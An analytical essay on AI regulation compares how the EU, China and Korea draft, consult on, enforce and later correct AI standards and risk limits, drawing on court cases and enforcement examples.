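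The practical case for separate workshops is that developers know things about their models that nobody else does and may not want to discuss them in front of competitors. But a workshop about what can be tested can easily turn into one about what companies are willing to accept. It is unclear whose comments, if any, led the drafters to drop the duty to name an unacceptable level of risk.

The AI Act also created an Advisory Forum, in which companies, civil society and academics advise the Commission. It held only its second meeting on 16 November 2026 (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*). By then the Code was more than a year old, and the first harmonised standard had already been cited.

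### China names its drafters

The preface to GB/T 45654-2025, the standard with the 90 per cent pass mark, lists 41 drafting organisations.

| Kind of organisation | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 23 | DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud |
| State institutes and laboratories | 10 | The national computer emergency response centre, an institute of the Ministry of Public Security |
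| Universities | 8 | Tsinghua, Peking, China University of Political Science and Law |
| Consumer, labour or rights groups | 0 | None |

Companies make up 56 per cent of the list, almost the same as the share of corporations and consultancies in Corporate Europe Observatory's count, although one figure counts organisations and the other counts people. The Chinese companies had less room to weaken the standard than one might expect from their numbers, because the government had already chosen which harms it should cover and the regulator runs its own tests.

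DeepSeek, Baidu and MiniMax helped to write a test that their own models must pass. Letting providers choose the questions makes it easier for a company to ensure that it passes.

The 23 companies don't all want the same thing, though. Qihoo, Topsec and Sangfor sell security products, so they may gain from stricter requirements. CSET notes that the final version contains much more detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data than an earlier draft did. The added detail means more work for model developers, even though companies were in the majority.

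The preface also names 84 individual drafters, without their employers. An outsider who thinks a clause favours cloud companies can at least see which cloud companies helped write the standard, and nobody can do that for a European standard. TC260 also published the Chinese text free on its website on 30 June 2025, four months before it took effect.

China tells the public much less about what happened to their comments. TC260 allowed about two weeks for comments on its first draft in October 2023, and about two months on the draft national standard in May 2024. After the first round, it dropped its ban on errors in answers, which was impossible to comply with, very likely in part because of the comments. But the published texts don't explain the change, so readers can't tell who asked for it or which other requests TC260 rejected.

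Many companies were in the drafting group, so they could make their case there as well as in the comment period. A parent worried about a chatbot's advice to a teenager could only submit a comment, and no organisation on the list had the job of representing her.

### Korea consults, then postpones the hard questions

In Korea, the Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for the decree, the notices and the guidelines. A task force worked on the drafting, and specialist agencies such as the Telecommunications Technology Association helped with the guidelines. The AI Safety Institute is the natural adviser on the largest models, but neither the institute nor the association can make the rules binding.

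This makes responsibility clearer than in the EU, because voters who dislike a Korean requirement know which minister to blame. However, the same ministry must also promote the AI industry.

Korea's Administrative Procedures Act normally requires at least 40 days for comments on draft legislation, and the agency proposing it must tell commenters what it did with their opinions. The formal consultation on the AI decree lasted 40 days and ended on 22 December 2025. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, so the ministry had 31 days, including the New Year holiday, to read the comments, revise the decree and get it through the cabinet. That was enough time to correct details but hardly enough to rethink the approach.

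Industry associations, civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission made submissions. The commission is a state body with a legal mandate to speak about rights, so it has legal expertise and some standing to speak for the people affected. The ministry has to consider the commission's opinion but doesn't have to follow it.

The ministry deferred the harder questions. For example, the trade association CCIA asked for separate duties for AI developers and for companies that build AI into their services, but the Act puts both under one term, which a decree can't change. The ministry neither accepted nor rejected the request and left it to its working group on reforming the Act.

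That is defensible, because the National Assembly should decide such questions. Civil society's main requests, such as bans on some uses of AI and better remedies for the people affected, also need amendments. Civil society has seats in the working group, so the group may consider these requests. The publicly known agenda items come from BSA, an industry association, and are the ones its members care about.

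An amendment to the Act has also created a duty to hear people who are disadvantaged in using AI, such as older people who can't manage a chatbot at a government office. Ministries can easily overlook them. As worded, the duty doesn't cover people who are affected only by someone else's use of AI, such as a job applicant whom an employer's software rejects.

### What each system lacks

Setting a limit on risk takes technical knowledge, legal judgment and the authority to accept risk for other people. With hiring software, an engineer can measure how often it rejects qualified women, and a lawyer can judge whether a gap between men's and women's rejection rates is unlawful discrimination. But neither can accept the remaining risk on the applicants' behalf. That requires someone who was chosen by the people at risk or given the task by an elected body.

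| | Technical expertise | Legal expertise | Standing to speak for people at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Strong in companies, short for data and bias | Seven Commission officials advise, but few members are rights specialists | Some, without a vote |
| China | Plentiful | One specialised law university among 41 drafters | None among the drafters |
| Korea | Growing, mostly in state agencies | Strong in the ministry and the Human Rights Commission | Can comment, and has some seats in the reform group |

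In the EU, the standards committee is short of technical expertise, even though many of its members come from technology companies. According to ETUC, Commission representatives told the Copenhagen plenary that the delays were largely due to this shortage. Davenport, who heads the working group drafting the standards on data and bias, asks for more input in his slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, especially on the governance of datasets. His outline of the bias standard includes the note "help welcomed" beside the clause on measures of bias.

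Korea appears to lack capacity to evaluate dangerous models, since an industry executive called in October 2026 for the country to build its own. China's drafting group includes the leading universities and model developers, so its main shortage is of independent voices rather than expertise.

Showing that a group represents the public is also harder than campaigners sometimes admit. Union members elect their leaders, but many job applicants don't belong to a union, and nobody elected the staff of digital rights groups. Such groups can point out harms that companies overlook, and they have no profit to protect, but their approval doesn't amount to public consent.

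### Should experts decide?

One argument for leaving requirements to experts is that legislators might get them wrong. A parliament writing its own test for skin cancer apps might choose overall accuracy, but because most moles are harmless, an app could score well without ever finding a cancer. The European Commission also says that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people with deep technical knowledge and industry experience, and that companies are the main users of the result. A standard won't protect the public if companies can't apply it. Experts can also update a test within months, while amending a law may take years.

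The reply is that setting a limit on risk means deciding who bears harm, and expertise doesn't entitle anyone to decide that. In an interview with Corporate Europe Observatory, Natalia Giorgi of ETUC accepted that leaving technical details out of the law has some advantage, but she objected to letting private organisations make decisions about fundamental rights.

When politicians choose the limits and experts choose the measurements, the choice of measurement can settle the political question, as the unfinished clause on measures of bias illustrates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a certificate, which 50 of the men and 30 of the women have. Hiring software selects exactly the people with the certificate. Comparing error rates shows no bias, because the software made no errors, but comparing selection rates shows a gap of 20 percentage points. To close that gap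 while still selecting 80 people, the software would have to turn down 10 men who have the certificate and choose 10 women who don't.

An engineer can calculate both measures but can't determine which one is right, because that depends on whether the certificate is really necessary, why fewer women have it, and how much an employer should do about it. If the committee writes the first measure into a technical clause, it has answered these questions, perhaps without noticing. Most politicians wouldn't notice either, since few will read the clause.

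Experts should therefore write the tests, but they should not make the final decision when the choice of measure or limit shifts harm from one group to another. In those cases, they should set out the options and their likely effects, and someone who answers to voters should choose between them and give reasons. In Korea that could be the minister, and in the EU the Commission, which already has to approve each standard before it has legal effect. The Chinese regulator could also publish reasons, although voters can't remove it.

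People at risk also need a representative at the drafting meetings who can recognise such a clause while it is still a draft. If at most five people in a country write the standards, a small delegation would be enough. At €100,000 a year each, five specialists working only on AI on behalf of consumers, workers and patients would cost €500,000 a year, less than a third of what the EU already gives Small Business Standards.

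## Can regulators and courts correct a bad requirement?

Regulators in Korea, the EU and China can usually act against a dangerous AI product faster than anyone can change the requirement that allowed it. Courts can help when a rule is unlawful or a product has injured someone, but they rarely set a new limit themselves. Requirements without a numerical limit are the hardest to correct because courts and objectors have no figure to challenge.

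### Objecting to a European standard

The European Commission can refuse to cite a standard, or cite it with restrictions. Once a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection under Article 11 of the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation, explaining which legal requirement the standard fails to satisfy. The Commission consults a committee of national representatives, then keeps the citation, restricts it or withdraws it. A patients' group can't object itself, so it would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

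Withdrawal removes the presumption of conformity but doesn't put a better limit in the standard. CEN and CENELEC have to do that by revising the text, or the Commission has to write common specifications.

Germany's dispute over flooring standards shows how long an objection can take. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not demand extra national approval for construction products that already carried the EU's CE mark. If Germany thought a standard was inadequate, it had to use the procedures in EU law. It did so in August 2015, objecting to several harmonised standards, including EN 14342 on wood flooring and EN 14904 on indoor sports floors. Germany argued that the standards lacked adequate methods for assessing the chemicals that floors can release into indoor air. In January 2017 the Commission kept both standards in the Official Journal, with restrictions that fell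 short of what Germany wanted. Germany sued, lost in the General Court in April 2019 and lost its appeal in December 2020, five years and four months after its objection.

A state that objected to an AI standard might have a better chance, because the test under Article 11 is whether the standard satisfies the law itself, not just the Commission's request, as it was under the construction rules. If the risk management standard is published without acceptable risk levels, CEN and CENELEC can point out that the request lets providers set most limits. The state could answer that Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, whatever the request left out.

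### What James Elliott changed

A standard can also reach the Court of Justice through an ordinary lawsuit. The builder James Elliott Construction used stone from Irish Asphalt under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and moisture. The floors cracked, and repairs cost the builder about €1.5 million. The builder sued Irish Asphalt, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had jurisdiction to interpret the harmonised standard for such stone.

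In October 2016 the Court ruled that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has published its reference. It also ruled that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was fit for sale under Irish contract law. A hospital that bought Birch's triage software could therefore have a claim under its purchase contract even if Birch had followed every clause of a cited standard.

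The ruling gives courts less power when a standard sets no limit. Judges can decide what "state of the art" means in a clause, but they can hardly read a 1 per cent limit into a standard that expressly lets the provider choose the level. The Court also didn't decide whether it could annul a harmonised standard.

A new EU directive on product liability will soon give injured people another route. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the provider was careless. Following a voluntary standard is not a complete defence. The directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so an applicant whom biased software rejects can't claim under it.

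### When a compliant system is still dangerous

Article 82 of the AI Act lets a national market surveillance authority act without waiting for a better standard. If the authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the company to remove the danger by a deadline. The authority must also inform the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission then decides whether the measure was justified.

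For Birch, the authority could demand a lower rate of missed patients or a nurse's review of uncertain cases. Either measure could save many people from harm while the standard stayed the same. Birch's limit allows 80 more missed patients a year than Alder's, or about 425 more over a dispute as long as Germany's.

The Act requires a review of the standard in only some of these cases. If an authority acts against a system that breaks the Act, and the Commission traces the fault to a harmonised standard, Article 81 requires it to start the same review that follows a formal objection. Article 82, which covers systems that comply with the Act but still endanger people, does not automatically require this review, although such systems are the clearest sign that a rule is wrong.

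The duties for Annex III high-risk systems start in December 2027, so authorities have not yet used Article 82 against a system covered by them. From then, a provider that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, usually whichever is higher. For general-purpose models, the AI Office has so far requested information but has not announced a fine.

### Korean orders and fines

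According to the law firm Shin & Kim, Korea's Minister of Science and ICT can open a fact-finding investigation after receiving a complaint or learning of a possible breach of the AI Basic Act's transparency or safety duties. The minister can then order the company to correct the breach or suspend the service.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000 by Semafor's conversion. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains that a company can be fined at once for failing to tell users in advance about high-impact or generative AI, or for failing to appoint a required domestic representative. For unlabelled output and breaches of the high-impact duties, the minister must first issue a corrective order. *South Korea Trends and Developments* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company that breaches the high-impact duties can be fined only if it ignores the order.

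For a large company, the threat of suspension matters far more than the fine. An independent test priced at 100 million won costs more than three times the maximum fine. Korea's privacy regulator has imposed much larger penalties under a different law. In April 2021 it ordered the start-up Scatter Lab to pay about 103 million won, mainly for training its chatbot Iruda on people's private messages without valid consent.

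Companies objected to the investigations as well as the fines. In 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported that the government might ease its investigative powers by decree, amid fears that a single investigation could cripple a start-up. The ministry settled on a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. Ordinary enforcement will start in late January 2027 at the earliest, so there is no record yet of how the ministry uses its powers.

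The grace period does not settle what the minister should order. If Career00, the invented hiring company, had no risk management plan, the minister could order it to write one. If it had a plan that allowed a gap of 15 percentage points between men and women, neither the Act nor the notice would contain a numerical limit for the minister to enforce. If the minister ordered Career00 to reduce the gap anyway, the company could ask an administrative court to cancel the order, and the ministry would have to defend a limit it had never published.

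### Korean courts and the missing number

Article 107 of Korea's constitution lets courts review whether a decree or other administrative rule is lawful when a case depends on it. A company that received an order for missing the proposed 24-hour deadline for incident reports could argue that the notice setting that deadline went beyond what the Act delegates. If the court agreed, it would refuse to apply the deadline in that case. The ministry would then have good reason to change the notice, but the court wouldn't write a new deadline.

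Korea's Constitutional Court can hear a complaint from someone whose basic rights a rule directly infringes. The person must normally file it within 90 days of learning of the infringement and within a year of when it happened. These deadlines are difficult for people harmed by AI, who may not know that a company used it.

A climate case suggests how Korea's Constitutional Court might treat a law that lacks a limit. In March 2020 a group of young people challenged the country's targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. In August 2024 the Court let the 2030 target stand, but held that the climate act violated the constitution because it set no quantitative targets for 2031 to 2049. The Court gave the National Assembly until the end of February 2026 to fix this.

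The judges were therefore more willing to object to a missing number than to replace an existing one. A similar case about AI would be harder to win because the AI Basic Act has no agreed unit of harm. Climate law already measured emissions in tonnes, which made the gap easy to see. The case also took more than four years, and many AI products will change greatly in that time.

### What a guideline can do in court

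Ignoring a non-binding guideline doesn't by itself break the law, but it can hurt a company in a lawsuit. Suppose Career00 skips the monthly comparison between groups that the ministry's sample file describes, and a rejected applicant sues for negligence. The applicant can use the guideline as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The court can give the guideline weight or decide that the comparison was unnecessary. A company that followed the whole guideline can likewise use it as evidence that it was careful, so a lax guideline may make compensation harder to win.

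Guidelines can also narrow a law. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, describes how the ministry reduced the reach of the AI Basic Act by interpreting it rather than asking the National Assembly to amend it. The ministry's guideline on high-impact AI excludes companies that only use AI in their own business from the term "AI business operator". An employer that buys hiring software is therefore only a "user" and has no operator's duty to protect its applicants. Park helped draft proposals to amend the Act, so he is not a neutral observer, but he bases this account on the guideline's wording.

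A court could read the Act more broadly and find that the employer had duties from the start. The employer could probably still avoid a fine, because Korean law excuses people who had a justifiable reason to think their conduct was lawful. The applicants, however, would have had no protection before the ruling.

The same uncertainty affects banks that build their own AI for loan decisions. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports lawyer Kang Ji-won's warning that such a bank could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duty to tell applicants about the AI. Kang wants the law to rule out this argument, because applicants who don't know about the AI can't challenge its result. At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service said that the Act deals too little with compensation and with how developers and operators share responsibility.

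### Stopping a service in China

China's internet regulator has the most power before a service launches, because it can refuse the filing. After launch, the authorities can order corrections, suspend the service, and make the provider explain its training data and algorithms.

Chinese regulators have used these powers. In 2024 a district internet office in Chongqing warned the operator of an AI writing website that had generated banned content, and made it switch off the writing function for 15 days. Another Chongqing district office ordered a company to stop offering ChatGPT through its website, which it had been doing without a safety assessment. In the first phase of a national campaign against AI misuse in 2025, the authorities took action against more than 3,500 AI products. These cases concerned prohibited content, missing assessments and misuse, and none of them tested whether 90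 per cent is the right pass mark.

In China, it is hard for a company or a citizen to challenge a requirement in court. Chinese courts do not accept lawsuits directly against regulations, departmental rules or other generally applicable documents. Someone who challenges a particular decision can ask the court to examine a lower-ranking document on which the decision was based, but not departmental rules such as the Interim Measures. Even if the court finds the document unlawful, it can only disregard it in that case and recommend a change. A company that sued over the loss of its filing would also be suing the regulator that decides on its next application.

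People can complain to the authorities about a service or sue the provider over a particular harm. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI company to pay 10,000 yuan after its service generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, without permission. The court used duties in the Interim Measures, such as having a complaints channel, to judge whether the company had taken enough care. In a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim by a user who got false information about a university from a chatbot. It held that providers must take reasonable steps to improve accuracy but don't have to guarantee correct answers. Neither the Interim Measures nor the national standard sets a maximum error rate for ordinary facts that the user could have relied on.

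### How quickly a number changes

The legal instrument that sets a number determines who can change it, though other things seem to matter more in practice. Korea's cabinet can change the 10^26 threshold by amending the decree. The Commission can change the EU's 10^25 threshold by delegated act, unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. TC260 can prepare a new version of the Chinese standard, which the state standards agencies then issue.

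| System | Number or rule | Start | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Start date of the high-risk duties | Proposal to delay, November 2025 | Later dates in force, July 2026 | 8 months |
| EU | Lead in dry toy material, cut from 13.5 to 2 mg per kg | New scientific opinion, April 2010 | Lower limit applied, October 2018 | 8½ years |
| Korea | First incident report, from 7 days to 24 hours | First draft, September 2025 | New draft, August 2026 | 11 months, apparently not final by mid-November |
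| China | Ban on errors in chatbot answers | First draft, October 2023 | Dropped, February 2024 | 4 months |
| China | 90 per cent pass mark | First draft, October 2023 | Same figure in the final standard, April 2025 | No change in 18 months |

In the toy case, the EU's food safety authority had found no evidence of a safe level of exposure to lead, but the higher limit still applied for more than eight years. The quick changes either loosened a requirement or altered a draft that nobody yet had to follow. Five examples can't prove a general rule, but the pattern has a plausible cause. Companies that have designed products around a limit will resist a stricter one, and they know exactly what it would cost them, while the people it would protect often don't know that it would protect them.

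Even a draft requirement can be hard to change. Two days after the consultation on Korea's enforcement decree closed, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry would finalise the decree without major amendments. The ministry had rejected calls to suspend the duties, and a bill to delay them for three years had also failed.

### Vague now, better later?

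Korea's legislature chose to rely on later correction. Park recounts that in December 2024 the chair of the committee reviewing the AI bill said it should pass first and that amendments could resolve whatever was unfinished. The best argument for this approach is that numbers set early tend to persist, as China's pass mark has, even if they are wrong. Under a general duty, regulators can learn from the first products before choosing a number.

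A bad requirement can be corrected only if someone revisits it. The National Assembly has amended the Act quickly. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists amending acts from October 2025 and January 2026, both before the main law took effect. But none of the summer 2026 bills that 안 describes would set a limit on acceptable risk. They cover matters such as the permissions of AI agents, AI that assigns work to employees, and a labelling exemption for simple photo editing.

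Attention also tends to go to problems that companies notice. An applicant who never learns that software rejected her, for example, won't contact the ministry's help desk. By late September 2026 the desk had received 461 online queries about the Act, 212 of them about transparency duties such as labelling (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*).

Government policy now favours clarification over new duties. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reports that the National AI Strategy Committee adopted this principle in November, after members of the Assembly had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months. The committee would still support rapid legislation if a danger to life or basic rights materialised and existing law could not deal with it. This is a sensible way to control the number of bills, but people may have to suffer harm before a stricter limit becomes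 a priority.

Unwritten limits can also persist, just as written ones do. When the law leaves a limit open, companies choose their own, build products around it and later describe it as normal practice. This is how the industry's own practice came to set the limit for medical devices. Unwritten limits are harder to challenge than written ones because the public can't see them.

Legislators can reduce the risk from a badly chosen early threshold by giving it an expiry date. A Korean notice could set a maximum gap between groups in the results of hiring software, and let that limit lapse after two years unless the ministry published the test results and its reasons for keeping it. China could raise its pass mark to 95 per cent on a fixed date unless TC260 explained why models could not reach it. Companies would know the limit in advance, and the regulator would have to justify leaving it unchanged.
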